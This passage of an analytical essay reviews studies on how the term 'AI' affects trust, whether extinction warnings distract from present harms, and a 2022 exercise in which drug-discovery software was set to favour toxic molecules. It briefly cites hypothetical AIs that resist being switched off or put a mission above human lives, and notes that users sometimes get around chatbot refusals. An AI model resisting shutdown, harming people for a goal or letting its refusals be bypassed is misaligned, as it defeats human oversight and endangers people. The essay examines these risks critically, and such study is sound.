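People usually hear these terms in descriptions of what a system will do to someone, so the second experiment put the terms into short stories about a worker called Chris. Langer and colleagues took the stories from an earlier study by Min Kyung Lee. In one, the system assigns Chris to check a machine part in a factory, using data on which parts have failed before. In the other, Chris works at a call centre, and the system judges his performance from the content and tone of his calls.

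Each of the 622 people in the final sample read one story in which the decision-maker was either a human manager or a system described by one of six terms. They then rated, from 1 to 7, how fair the arrangement was and how much they trusted the decision-maker to do the job well. The six terms did not include "machine learning". The team had used a language model to group the original ten terms by similarity of meaning, and it put "machine learning" in the same group as "artificial intelligence" and "robot".

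At the call centre, people trusted the human manager most, with an average rating of 4.61. Among the systems, they trusted "artificial intelligence" least (2.48) and "sophisticated statistical model" most (3.67), with "algorithm" and "robot" just above 3. Fairness ratings followed much the same pattern. Although "computer program" had seemed harmless in the first experiment, its trust rating of 2.66 was barely higher than that of "artificial intelligence".

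The order changed at the factory, where "artificial intelligence" scored 4.94 for trust, in the middle of the systems, and "sophisticated statistical model" fell to the bottom with 4.60. In the regression, the statistical name raised trust by 1.131 points compared with "artificial intelligence" at the call centre. The factory result also includes an *interaction*, a correction for that combination of name and task, of −1.439, which leaves the statistical name 0.308 points behind. Changing the task from judging Chris to assigning him work raised trust in "artificial intelligence" by 2.445 points, more than twice the largest effect of any name, so people seem to care most about what the system will do to them.

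Langer and colleagues tentatively suggest that a system's name matters more when people already dislike how the system is used, because they then look harder for clues about it. This would count against the sceptics' view, since it implies that the word "AI" adds to objections people already have. In this case the objections are to a machine judging employees by their tone of voice, and they are mostly about present harms.

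The paper's own example of how wording can change a scientific result is weaker than it looks. Lee had found no significant difference between people's trust in a manager and in an "algorithm" to assign work. The new study found no significant difference for "computer program" or "robot" but found one for the other four terms, and the team concludes that the choice of term could have decided whether they confirmed Lee's result. But one of those four terms was "algorithm", the word Lee had used, so something other than the word must explain why the two studies' results differ, perhaps the participants, the year or chance.

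Both experiments have other limits. The participants were paid volunteers from the online service Prolific who answered in English, and the researchers did not measure what they would do with a real system. The researchers also expect names to matter less once people know how a system works or how often it is right. They posted the first version of *Look! It's a Computer Program! It's an Algorithm! It's AI!* in August 2021, fifteen months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, when few participants had probably talked at length with a machine that answered fluently. It is hard to guess how that experience would change the ratings, because a program that converses may seem more human-like than the words "artificial intelligence" did, but daily use also shows people its mistakes.

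### Advice from an "algorithm" or a "chatbot"

A newer paper from Chile, *The influence of terminology on use and preference in algorithmic systems* (Chacon, Montecino and colleagues, 2026), examined behaviour as well as opinions. The researchers first asked 115 people whether they would prefer advice from a human or from a system under one of several names. The tasks were predicting stock prices, chosen as an example of an objective question, and measuring romantic attraction, chosen as a subjective one. In a second study, they randomly assigned each of 568 people one of the names and one of the tasks, and measured how far each person followed the advice.

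The usual measure is the *weight of advice*. A person makes a first estimate, sees the advice, and then gives a final estimate:

$$\text{weight of advice}=\frac{\text{final estimate}-\text{first estimate}}{\text{advice}-\text{first estimate}}$$

If someone first expects a share price of 100, hears advice of 120 and settles on 110, the weight they give the advice is 0.5. The weight is 0 if they ignore the advice and 1 if they adopt it completely.

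In both studies participants preferred advice from an "algorithm" to advice from a "chatbot", and in the second they also gave more weight to advice labeled "algorithm". This held for romantic attraction as well as stock prices, whereas the effects in the German experiments depended heavily on the task. So a label can change what people do, at least when they have little other information. But the study's main contrast is between two names for software, and a preference for advice from an algorithm is weak evidence about whether "AI" makes anyone think of killer robots.

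It also doesn't quite match what people write online. In an earlier comment, Chacon took a year of Twitter posts and subtracted the percentage of negative ones from the percentage of positive ones. "Machine learning" came to 54%, "artificial intelligence" to 42%, "algorithm" to 15% and "chatbot" to 6%. He concluded that more human-sounding names might help people accept the technology, but in Langer's call centre "artificial intelligence" was the least trusted name. The people who post about machine learning may well be those who work with it or sell it, which would explain part of the difference. Even so, these studies together don't support the simple view that the word "AI" frightens the public and a technical term calms it.

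### What films do to beliefs

The naming claim also attributes the false expectations to science fiction, and many experts agree. For *Expert views about missing AI narratives*, Chubb, Reed and Cowling (2022) interviewed 25 scholars of AI and its future in the summer of 2020. They came from computing, engineering, the social sciences and the humanities. When the conversation turned to robots, the film they named most often was *The Terminator*, followed by *2001: A Space Odyssey*, which features the murderous computer HAL. One interviewee thought that the words "artificial intelligence" themselves bring the Terminator to mind, as the naming claim holds.

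All the interviewees disliked how stories about AI go to extremes, with the machine either solving every problem or destroying its makers. They wanted more stories about ordinary uses. One pointed out that much of AI's useful work happens in factories, farms, supply chains and postal sorting, where storytellers and most of the public rarely spend time. Another proposed testing any story about AI by replacing "AI" with "software" and seeing if it still makes sense. This is McDermott's trick, and *2001* passes the test surprisingly well. A third interviewee described HAL's crime as a specification error, because the system ranked the mission above the lives of the crew, and Omohundro's chess machine has the same fault.

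The interviews are weak evidence about the public, as Chubb and colleagues acknowledge. They studied which stories about AI a group of professionals believe are dominant, but did not count the stories or ask audiences what they took from them. They also admit that their questions encouraged people to start from the idea of two extremes. The experts mentioned much besides robots. When they described what people associate with AI, the first theme to emerge was surveillance and the loss of privacy, which suggests that the public already associated AI with present harms.

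The experts' confidence about the technology also looks dated. Almost all of them thought superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, belonged in fiction, although the paper says elsewhere that they disagreed about how likely it was. One called talk of AI as a threat "absolute nonsense", because the systems were inflexible and could do only narrowly defined tasks. That was a fair description of most products in 2020, but using it to dismiss what may come later makes it a forecast. In making that forecast, the experts relied on the narrowness premise as much as any engineer.

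To show that films change beliefs, researchers would have to randomly assign people to watch *The Terminator* or another thriller, then ask them about AI immediately and again some weeks later. The delay matters because a frightening film can affect people's mood for an evening without changing their considered opinions. A survey that found more fear among science fiction fans would be much weaker evidence, since people who already find the subject frightening or fascinating may choose those films. Comparisons between countries have a similar weakness. One interviewee said that people in Japan don't share the Western fear of robots, and another said that Japanese AI characters are generally not murderous. Even if both are right, the films might reflect the attitude instead of causing it.

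### Strong and weak stories

Bory, Natale and Katzenbach (2024), in *Strong and weak AI narratives*, sort narratives by the kind of AI they describe. This is better than treating fiction as the source of error and factual reporting as the cure, as sceptics often do. A *strong* narrative gives AI human-like or superhuman faculties, as in stories about conscious machines or superintelligence. A *weak* narrative is about particular systems that do limited jobs, such as voice assistants and translators, and the effects of using them. Bory, Natale and Katzenbach think that these limited systems affect people's lives more and deserve the central place in public debate.

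Both strong and weak narratives occur in fiction and outside it. Steven Soderbergh's film *Kimi* (2022) is a thriller about a voice assistant and surveillance, with a weak narrative. News reports about chatbots that have supposedly come to life are strong narratives in factual form. People also form such narratives privately. One user of the companion chatbot Replika may believe that it has feelings, while another sees it as software that imitates conversation.

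The main example given is Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer whose job was to check a language model for hateful and discriminatory output. In 2022, after long conversations with the model, he became convinced that it was sentient. It had a dry, technical name, LaMDA (Language Model for Dialogue Applications), and Lemoine knew far more about the software than the public did. The way it talked persuaded him, much as ELIZA's conversation had affected Weizenbaum's secretary half a century earlier. Both were reacting to the conversation itself, so renaming the field would have made no difference to either of them.

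Tucker (2025), in *WHO and artificial intelligence*, applied the distinction to eight reports that the World Health Organization published between 2021 and 2024 to anticipate new technologies. Strong narratives were rare and appeared only in introductory passages, where they helped to justify the urgency of the exercise. The rest of the text dealt with specific uses in health care and with problems such as poor data, bias and unequal access. These reports show that an organisation can use the word "AI" for years and still focus on narrow systems. Barancová and Sileno are studying the European Union's discourse in the same way.

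The distinction between "strong" and "weak" AI goes back to the philosopher John Searle, who in 1980 used "strong AI" for the view that a suitably programmed computer really has a mind. Whether a system has a mind is a separate question from how many tasks it can do. Bory and colleagues merge the two by equating "strong" with "general" and "weak" with "narrow", so they classify every existing system, including large language models, as weak and limited to one domain. That is right for a chess program but, like Bender's similar claim, wrong for language models, which may cover many domains without having any inner life. A warning about existential risk from a mindless general system that runs commands nobody wanted therefore fits neither category. Calling such a system "strong" associates the warning with stories about conscious robots, and a reader could easily dismiss them together.

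### From human-like to dangerous

None of these studies asked people whether AI might cause human extinction. Langer and colleagues measured whether a name makes a system sound human-like. Using their result against existential risk requires the further claim that seeing AI as more human-like makes people more inclined to believe it could destroy humanity.

Their data give this idea some indirect support. In the table above, the correlation between the average ratings for human-likeness and controllability is about −0.75, where −1 would be a perfect inverse relation. Terms that sounded more human-like also tended to sound harder to control. However, ten terms is a small sample, and the correlation is across terms rather than people, so it doesn't show that the participants who thought a system had a mind were the ones who doubted that anyone could control it. A person can also think a system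 is hard to control but expect it to cause only minor problems, such as incorrect invoices, rather than extinction.

Seeing AI as human-like could even make people less afraid of it. A human-like machine in a story may be a friend, like the lonely robot in *WALL-E*, and people who believe that AI has emotions and a conscience might expect it to show mercy. Omohundro's chess machine, by contrast, is frightening because it needs no human feelings to resist being switched off. Somebody could strongly disagree with all eight statements on the anthropomorphism scale and still accept his whole argument.

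If the name "artificial intelligence" increases belief in existential risk only by making systems seem more human-like, its total effect is the difference it makes to human-likeness multiplied by the effect of human-likeness on belief. "Artificial intelligence" scores about 1.1 standard deviations above "computer program" on human-likeness and about 0.5 above "machine learning". If each standard deviation of human-likeness raised belief by 0.2 standard deviations, a number chosen only for illustration, then saying "computer program" instead would lower belief by about 0.22 standard deviations, and saying "machine learning" would lower it by about 0.1. Those changes would be small, and most of the belief would have to come from something other than the name.

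The specialists in Field's survey didn't need films to know what "AI" means, and most of them still thought that catastrophic risks should concern researchers. They may be wrong, but a misleading name is a poor explanation of why they think so. For the general public, a fairer test would give everyone the same short argument about off switches, vary only whether the term used is "artificial intelligence", "machine learning" or "a computer program", and ask how likely they think extinction is. If the answers barely differed, a sceptic would have to find fault with the argument itself.

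## Experiments on whether talk of extinction distracts from present harms

Step 5 of the objection, that talk of existential risk directs attention to the wrong place, depends on the distraction hypothesis. Alex Hanna, director of research at the Distributed AI Research Institute, and Emily Bender argue for it in *AI Causes Real Harm. Let's Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype* (printed in Scientific American as "Theoretical AI Harms Are a Distraction"). They want people to focus instead on wrongful arrests, deepfake pornography, discrimination in housing and health care, and software that helps employers underpay their workers. On their account, companies publish bad research that exaggerates what their models can do, "AI doomers" cite it, and regulators end up worrying about imaginary scenarios. Their example is from the summer of 2023, when AI executives met President Biden and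 made voluntary promises, which Hanna and Bender call toothless, about "the most significant sources of AI risks".

A June 2023 editorial in *Nature*, "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today", had made a similar case. Swoboda and colleagues find two main complaints in it. The first is that stories about an all-powerful machine encourage countries to race to build it, which brings investment to technology companies and weakens calls for regulation. The second is that the stories let a small group of executives and technologists dominate the discussion. A month earlier, Mittelstadt and Wachter (2023), two professors at the Oxford Internet Institute, had connected the complaint with films. They urged people to notice when "sci-fi is dressed up as science" and to attend to today's problems.

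Seth Lazar, Jeremy Howard and Arvind Narayanan made a more careful claim about priorities in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023), a response to the extinction statement of May 2023. They argued that a global priority should be urgent as well as important, as the pandemic and the war in Ukraine were. In their view, the executives who signed the statement should have shut down their data centres and handed everything over to governments if they really thought that existing systems or their immediate successors might kill everyone. None of them did, so presumably they thought the danger was further off.

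Blake Richards and his co-authors, in Noema's *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, would wait for certain red flags before making extinction risk a priority. One is a fully automated economy, because without one even a superintelligent machine would need people to supply its chips and electricity. The dispute is therefore partly about when to prioritize extinction risk, though someone would still have to watch for the red flags.

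### Price's reply to Nature

The philosopher Huw Price thought that *Nature*'s editors had overlooked a basic rule of safety: the more disastrous a possible failure, the more improbable it must be before we can safely ignore it. He sets out this rule in *Big bang, low bar* (Price, 2024). An early version of his reply, *Nature and the Machines* (Price and Connelly, 2023), came out within weeks of the editorial.

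Price gives no formula, but a simple one shows how the rule works. Suppose we are willing to ignore any risk whose expected loss is below some small amount $c$. If the disaster would cost $L$, we can ignore it only when its probability is below

$$p^{*}=\frac{c}{L}$$

so a disaster a thousand times as bad has to be a thousand times less likely.

Price's main example is the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in 1986 and killed its crew of seven. Engineers at the company that supplied the rubber seals had warned that cold weather could make them fail, but their managers overruled them after NASA officials objected to a delay. NASA's management said it aimed for a risk of catastrophic failure of 1 in 100,000, while its engineers thought the true figure was about 1 in 100. For AI, Price suggests commercial aviation as a rough standard, with about one serious accident in 10 million flights,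 and he treats that as the maximum acceptable risk. Ng's figure for extinction within a century is also 1 in 10 million, so one of the lowest estimates in the debate only just meets Price's standard, although the risk of a single flight is hardly comparable to the risk over a century.

The rule can also be too strict. If a 1 in 100,000 chance of losing seven people was tolerable, then by the same formula the tolerable chance of losing eight billion is about one in 100 trillion. No one could show that any new technology is that safe. Philosophers call the general problem *Pascal's mugging*, because anyone could make us do almost anything by threatening a large enough disaster. Price replies that the problem doesn't arise here, since the probabilities that experts give for an AI disaster are far from tiny. His reply relies on those experts, and he admits that major figures disagree. He puts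 the burden of proof on those who would set the risk aside, because their mistake would do more harm.

Price seems right that the editors could not justify calling the warnings "fearmongering". But his rule concerns whether a risk deserves attention. One could accept it and still believe, as the editors also claimed, that attention to this risk distracts from present harms. Price answers that good regulation has to deal with both, so the same people should work on them together. This is sensible advice, but it doesn't show whether the two compete for attention in practice.

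### Three experiments from Zurich

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), two political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested whether talk of extinction distracts ordinary readers from the present harms of AI. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* reports three online experiments with 10,800 people in total. The researchers *preregistered* all three, which means they recorded their hypotheses before collecting the data, so they could not choose convenient ones afterwards.

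Hoes and Gilardi ran Study 1 on 1 February 2024 with 3,000 Americans, Study 2 on 21 May with 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and Study 3 on 13 June with 4,800 Americans. Nobody took part twice. In each study, one group read five headlines, with the opening text of each article, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. A second group read five about immediate risks, a third read five about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. They had asked ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that the groups' reading would differ in subject but not in style.

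Participants then rated existential risks, immediate risks and benefits. In Study 1 they rated AI's *capability*, meaning how likely it was that AI "will cause or be capable of causing" each problem. Hoes and Gilardi later suspected that this question mixed up how probable a problem is with how bad it would be. In Study 2 they asked separately about *likelihood*, the chance of the outcome within ten years, and *impact*, how significant it would be if it happened. In Study 3 they used all three measures.

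The table lists the effects of the existential headlines in points on each scale. With 69 preregistered hypotheses across the three studies, some effects would look real by chance, so the last column gives p-values that Hoes and Gilardi adjusted for the number of tests.

| What people rated | Study | Scale | Effect | Adjusted p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability for existential harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | <0.01 |
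| Capability for existential harm | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| Capability for existential harm | 3 | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| Capability for immediate harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | <0.01 |
| Capability for immediate harm | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Capability for immediate harm | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
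| Impact of immediate harm | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact of immediate harm | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The headlines made people think AI more capable of causing an existential catastrophe. Six of the seven effects on immediate harm are also positive, whereas most should be negative if the headlines had drawn concern away from present harms. In Study 1, the extinction headlines clearly made AI seem more capable of causing immediate harm. Perhaps a frightening story about AI makes people more suspicious of it in general. Study 3 gave only weak support for that increase, so it would be wrong to conclude that talk of extinction helps people who work on bias.

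The exception is the perceived impact of immediate harms in Study 2, which fell by 0.42 points. The adjusted p-value was 0.051, just above the conventional threshold, but that is not a good reason to dismiss the result. Such a fall is plausible, because someone who has just read about the end of humanity may find a biased hiring decision less serious, even if it seems as likely as before. In Study 3, however, perceived impact rose slightly. The unadjusted p-value of 0.45 implies a 95% confidence interval of roughly −0.18 to +0.40, which excludes a fall as large as the one in Study 2. The average of the two estimates is about −0.15 on a scale from 1 to 10. If the effect is real, it is probably small, although the British participants, whom Study 3 did not include, may have reacted differently.

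Even after reading about extinction, participants still rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones. They rated the two about equally for impact, which is odd, because a biased algorithm hardly seems to matter as much as a catastrophe for the whole species. They may have rated anything that sounded serious highly. If so, the impact scale poorly measures how much worse people think one outcome is than another, and we should be cautious about both impact results.

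The experiments were also a weak test of whether talk of extinction distracts from present harms. The headlines changed beliefs about existential risk itself only modestly, since an effect of 0.28 is 7% of the distance from 1 to 5. Five headlines that barely change someone's mind about extinction are unlikely to make them worry less about other things. Someone who reads such stories every week for a year might react differently, and we can't tell from the published results whether even the small changes lasted until the next day.

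### From concern to attention

The distraction hypothesis is most plausible for limited resources, such as committee time, grants and front-page coverage, because giving more to one kind of risk leaves less for the other. Ratings of concern are not limited in this way, since a participant can rate both kinds of risk 9 out of 10.

Even there, the claim could mean two things. If $T$ is the total attention that people give to AI's risks and $s$ is the share that goes to present harms, then present harms receive

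$$A=sT$$

Suppose that before 2023 present harms got 90 of every 100 hours of attention. If warnings about extinction cut that share to 60% but doubled the total, present harms would now get 120 hours. Critics could cite the smaller share as evidence of distraction, even though advocates could count the 30 extra hours as a benefit. Most of the argument in the press has been about shares, but people who suffer from present harms have more reason to care about the hours.

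Narayanan has said publicly that he was wrong about the distraction argument, and that he changed his mind more than a year before Hoes and Gilardi's paper appeared. He distinguishes distraction in individual opinions, which they studied, from distraction among the groups of advocates who influence policy, and he thinks the second kind has not happened either. He cites President Biden's 2023 executive order and later cases in which people concerned with AI safety and people concerned with AI ethics benefited from each other's work, although they were generally unwilling to cooperate.

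*Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) analysed English-language news from 27 countries published between January 2022 and October 2024. The researchers used GPT-4o, a language model, to extract 47,731 negative effects of AI from about 16,000 articles. Of the six categories they sorted these effects into, societal risks were the most common, followed by legal and rights-related risks, content safety, cognitive risks, existential risks and environmental risks. The researchers could retrieve only 26% of the articles they had identified, partly because of paywalls, so subscription newspapers may be underrepresented. Still, the ranking is hard to reconcile with the idea that editors let extinction crowd other AI risks out of the news.

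Coverage did become more anxious after OpenAI released ChatGPT. *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (2024) reports that the share of danger-related language in AI coverage rose from 1.76% to 2.19%, an increase of about a quarter. Journalists also referred more often to "AI risks" or "AI dangers" without saying which ones they meant. This may be a more serious problem than distraction, because a reader who sees only "AI risks" cannot tell whether the writer is worried about a biased algorithm or the end of the world.

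The public showed little interest in extinction itself. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) examined Google searches from August 2021 to September 2025. Searches for "AI extinction" peaked in late May 2023, when the extinction statement came out, but stayed very low throughout. Searches for "AI suicide" rose far higher in August 2025, after news reports about Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California who had killed himself after long conversations with a chatbot. Searches for "AI regulation", which had been close to zero until then, rose at the same time. Search figures are a crude measure of what people care about, as Trippenbach and colleagues admit, but in these figures a present harm raised public interest in regulation more than any warning about extinction had.

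### Funders and legislators

The case for distraction is stronger for funding. AlgorithmWatch's *Engaging with Long term AI Risk Narratives* (2025) notes that the foundation Open Philanthropy has directed $336 million to AI safety research focused on *alignment*, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. By comparison, in August 2023 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League, a well-known organisation that works on bias, $1.33 million over three years.

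The difference is enormous, but it isn't evidence of distraction unless the larger sum would otherwise have gone to work on present harms. A foundation that cares mainly about human extinction might have spent it on preventing pandemics instead. The Ford grant was also larger than the Algorithmic Justice League's previous grant of $0.57 million over five years, and in November 2023 ten American philanthropies promised more than $200 million for work on present harms. Swoboda and colleagues also point out that funding for AI ethics organisations has continued. Researchers may be scarcer than money, and a graduate who accepts a grant to study alignment isn't studying housing discrimination that year.

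Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026), in a review of 81 academic papers for the journal AI and Ethics, make the strongest claim about governments. They write that the story of catastrophic AI is already influencing policy and creating "political lock-in effects", meaning that early decisions based on the story make it harder to change course later. They mention that Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, repeated the extinction warning in a September 2023 speech, and that Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist and prominent voice on existential risk, was later appointed to chair a working group on the European code of practice for general-purpose models. They also cite SB 1047, the bill on catastrophic risk that California's governor vetoed, and the alliance between Elon Musk and President Trump.

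These examples show that people who worry about extinction have been heard, but not that this led any government to neglect a present harm. The California bill is a particularly poor example of lock-in because it never became law. According to Swoboda and colleagues, one of the governor's reasons for vetoing it was that it focused on the largest models and overlooked smaller, specialised ones that might be just as disruptive. The American example is also doubtful, because Trippenbach and colleagues, who want stricter rules, expect the Trump administration to favour faster development over reducing risks, which is not what people worried about extinction have asked for.

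Bareis and colleagues also argue from principle that because public attention is limited, any attention spent on one possible future "inevitably" comes from another future or a present problem. This is true if the total is fixed, but the attention could come from tax policy or football rather than from a present harm of AI. Their paper reviews what academics assume when they write about existential risk, and it does not measure how politicians or officials spend their time.

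Swoboda and colleagues reconstruct the distraction argument as the claim that talk of existential risk increases investment in AI, lets executives dominate policy, leads companies to direct discussion towards the future, and leads politicians to legislate for the future. They ask whether each effect has happened, whether talk of existential risk caused it, and whether it would distract anybody. Investment in generative AI did grow almost eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion, but ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for both the investment and the worry about existential risk. Executives do have great influence on policy, but they also had it in the tobacco and energy industries, where they usually played down the risks of their products.

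Their defence is least convincing on the international AI safety summit that Britain held in November 2023. They accept that it emphasised existential risk, but say this is natural for an international meeting, just as a climate summit deals with global warming before local air pollution. That may explain the choice of subject, but ministers and officials still spent the two days mostly on one kind of risk, so the summit is probably the first place to look for a real example of distraction.

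A legislature that has acted on catastrophic risk offers a better test, because we can check whether it also acted on present harms. In September 2025 California's governor signed a law requiring developers of the most advanced AI models to publish how they manage catastrophic risks. Two weeks later he signed another requiring operators of companion chatbots to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts. The legislature had passed both in the same session. This counts against the strongest form of the distraction hypothesis, but one state is a small sample, and we don't know whether the chatbot law would have been stricter if nobody had mentioned catastrophe.

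### Failing to persuade

Talk of extinction could also be unhelpful because it fails to persuade the people who hear it. Critics cannot easily say that it both distracts and fails to persuade the same audience, since warnings that people ignore can't distract them from much. Someone who believes both complaints has to say that the warnings distract legislators and funders but don't persuade voters.

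Trippenbach and colleagues have the most direct evidence that voters are unmoved by talk of extinction. They are campaigners who take the risk of extinction seriously and want to learn how to build public support for regulation. On 20 and 21 October 2025 they tested 18 short messages on 1,063 Americans, with three messages on each of six themes: children, jobs, inequality, mental health, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. Each participant answered 15 questions. Each question showed four randomly chosen messages, and the participant picked the most and least compelling reasons to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a representative.

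This method is called *maximum difference scaling*. If people saw a message $N$ times, chose it as best $B$ times and as worst $W$ times, a simple version of its score is

$$\text{score}=\frac{B-W}{N}$$

A message scores zero if people chose it as best and worst equally often. This method's advantage over ordinary ratings is that nobody can rate every message as excellent.

Messages about jobs scored highest on average, followed by those about children. Existential risk came last overall and was the worst or second-worst theme in most demographic groups. People aged 18 to 24 ranked it slightly higher, at fourth of six. Trippenbach and colleagues suggest that existential risk scored poorly because people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth and find it hard to engage with dangers they have never experienced. These explanations come from research on other subjects, and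 the team acknowledges that nobody has tested them on messages about AI.

The design also means that some message must come last, and a message can lose to one about children's safety and still be persuasive. The study had no control group that saw no messages, and it didn't check whether participants later signed anything. Individual wordings also mattered. One odd message, about an AI therapist who made the speaker doubt what was real, lowered the result for the whole mental health theme. Messages about weapons of mass destruction did moderately well, although such weapons are one of the main ways AI might contribute to a catastrophe. People may respond badly to extinction in the abstract but still worry about a particular way it could happen.

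A low score also doesn't mean that people disagree. In a YouGov poll of 1,001 American voters in July 2023, 70% agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. In the Zurich experiments, reading a few headlines somewhat strengthened people's belief that AI could cause a catastrophe. But when Trippenbach's organisation surveyed about 10,000 people in five countries in 2025, respondents ranked AI below problems such as war, climate change and unemployment. So it seems harder to get people to act on the warning than to accept it.

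A longer conversation may work better than a slogan. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) surveyed the audience at a Harvard talk on 11 March 2026 about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Trippenbach and colleagues had given the book's title as an example of a message that most people would dismiss. Nate Soares, who co-wrote the book, spoke for 13 minutes. The physicist Greg Kestin then questioned him for 35 minutes, raising counterarguments he had collected beforehand, and the audience asked questions for another 13.

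Of about 180 people present, 89 completed the same survey before and after. They estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power, assuming companies could develop it largely unimpeded. The average estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Twenty-nine people raised their estimates, six lowered them and 54 left them unchanged. The share who strongly agreed that the risk should be a global priority rose from 73% to 85%.

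The change depended on how much people already knew. Among the 15 who had heard a little about the subject before, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them, and the average rose by 12 percentage points. Among the 32 who had heard a great deal, the average rose by only 3 points. None of the ten self-described experts raised their estimates, and two lowered them. Kestin and Soares suggest that the experts may have found it easier to appreciate the counterarguments, such as the argument that models trained on human writing might understand human values better than earlier kinds of AI would have, but two people are too few to support any explanation.

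This is much weaker evidence than a randomised experiment. Soares was both the speaker and a co-author of the study, there was no control group, and people may have given the answers they thought the speaker wanted, even anonymously. The audience had also chosen to spend an evening on a book with that title, and its average estimate before the talk was already about three times the 16.2% average among AI researchers who had answered a similar question in 2023, so we can't tell how an hour of discussion would affect people who wouldn't have come. And since the newcomers were the easiest to persuade, a good speaker on the other side might have shifted their views just as far in the opposite direction.

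## A drug-discovery model that proposed poisons, 2022

A warning can be correct even if it fails to persuade people, so the objection also depends on what AI systems can do. Step 3 is reassuring only if narrow systems cannot cause a catastrophe, and in 2022 a small drug company published a result that makes this hard to assume.

Collaborations Pharmaceuticals looks for medicines for rare and infectious diseases, using software that proposes new molecules and predicts their effects in the body. According to Scientific American's *AI Drug Discovery Systems Might Be Repurposed to Make Chemical Weapons*, the company was invited in 2020 to speak at a Swiss conference on chemical and biological weapons about how people might misuse drug-discovery software. The company's software normally avoids toxic molecules. As an exercise, the chief executive, Sean Ekins, and a senior scientist, Fabio Urbina,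 set it to favour them instead. It listed 40,000 candidates in less than six hours on an ordinary computer. Some were known chemical weapons, and many others were new molecules predicted to be more toxic than a notorious nerve agent.

Urbina said the work "wasn't any different from something we had done before". He and Ekins didn't refine the list or test anything on it, and Paul Root Wolpe, a bioethicist at Emory University, thought they were right to stop there. Urbina, Ekins and their co-authors described the exercise in Nature Machine Intelligence and briefed the White House's science office.

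### A tool without a goal

The company's software posed none of the dangers of Omohundro's chess machine. It did one kind of job, it couldn't order chemicals or run a laboratory, and anyone could have switched it off. It was narrow AI and also *tool AI*, a system that computes an answer on request and does not pursue goals on its own.

The danger here is misuse, the route to catastrophe that step 2 of the objection leaves out. A murderer would need the software only for some specialised knowledge and would supply everything else.

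Ng's comparison with a hammer fits the case well, because a person made every choice that mattered. But a tool can still be dangerous enough to restrict. Governments limit access to explosives and poisons without supposing that these have intentions.

Narrowness may even remove a safeguard. GPT-4o gave moral reasons for refusing Thorstad's hypothetical cancer experiment. A program that handles only molecules can't refuse on moral grounds, so it will process a toxicologist's request and a poisoner's request in the same way. A general model can at least respond to the purpose of a request, although users sometimes get around a chatbot's refusals.

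### A list is not a weapon

Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who studies biodefence at George Mason University, told Scientific American that past weapons programmes have shown "time and again" that what seems possible in theory may not work in practice. Nobody made any of the new molecules. Their toxicity was only predicted, and some might be harmless, unstable or impossible to produce. The Future of Life Institute therefore goes too far when it writes that the exercise showed such systems "could generate thousands of novel chemical weapons". The exercise generated only descriptions of molecules, and a weapon also requires materials, skill and a means of delivery.

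A different reply is that the world already has plenty of poisons. von Csefalvay (2022), in *A different shade of grey*, calls the prospect of AI inventing chemical weapons an "unreasonable spectre", "as if we didn't already have enough of them". Some simple arithmetic shows why this is a good point. For an attack to succeed, the attacker has to get through every stage, so the chance of success is

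$$P=p_{\text{design}}\times p_{\text{materials}}\times p_{\text{making}}\times p_{\text{delivery}}$$

where each $p$ is the chance of getting through that stage after completing the ones before it. Suppose an attacker without AI has a 90% chance of finding a suitable agent, because chemists already know of many, and a 10% chance at each of the other three stages. Then $P$ is 0.0009. A perfect design tool would raise it only to 0.001. These numbers are invented, but on any similar numbers the tool solves the easiest part of the problem.

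If $N$ people try, the expected number of successes is $N\times P$, so a tool that encourages twice as many people to try could double the danger without improving anyone's chances. Elana Fertig, a specialist in quantitative sciences at Johns Hopkins, thinks that being able to list hazardous substances quickly could speed up the making of lethal weapons. A new substance might also be missing from the official lists of chemicals that governments watch. That possibility seems the best answer to von Csefalvay, though it holds only if the substance works.

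The company's scientists proposed precautions such as making users wait while somebody checked their credentials, or giving them access only through an interface that limited what they could request and how much. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley thinks regulation is premature until someone shows that the technology could readily help to develop weapons. Wanting better evidence is reasonable, but the most direct evidence would require making the weapon, which nobody can responsibly do. Researchers can still study the practical obstacles with harmless materials.

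### Models that work with biology

Much of the recent discussion concerns biology, partly because some biological agents spread by themselves. *Biological design tools* are AI models trained on large amounts of biological data, such as genetic sequences, that help researchers predict or design proteins and other parts of living things. Their uses include developing vaccines and cancer treatments. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a study of AI regulation in Britain, warns that these developments also lower the technical and financial barriers to misuse.

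*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, cites a count of 1,107 AI-enabled biological tools from 76 countries. Developers released almost as many in 2023 and 2024 as in the four years before. Of 57 leading tools that the analysts examined closely, 82.5% had at least one open-source component, and 61.5% of those they classed as potentially dangerous were fully open-source. That last percentage could mean as few as 8 of 13 tools. But once people have downloaded an open tool, its developer cannot take it back or check what they do with it.

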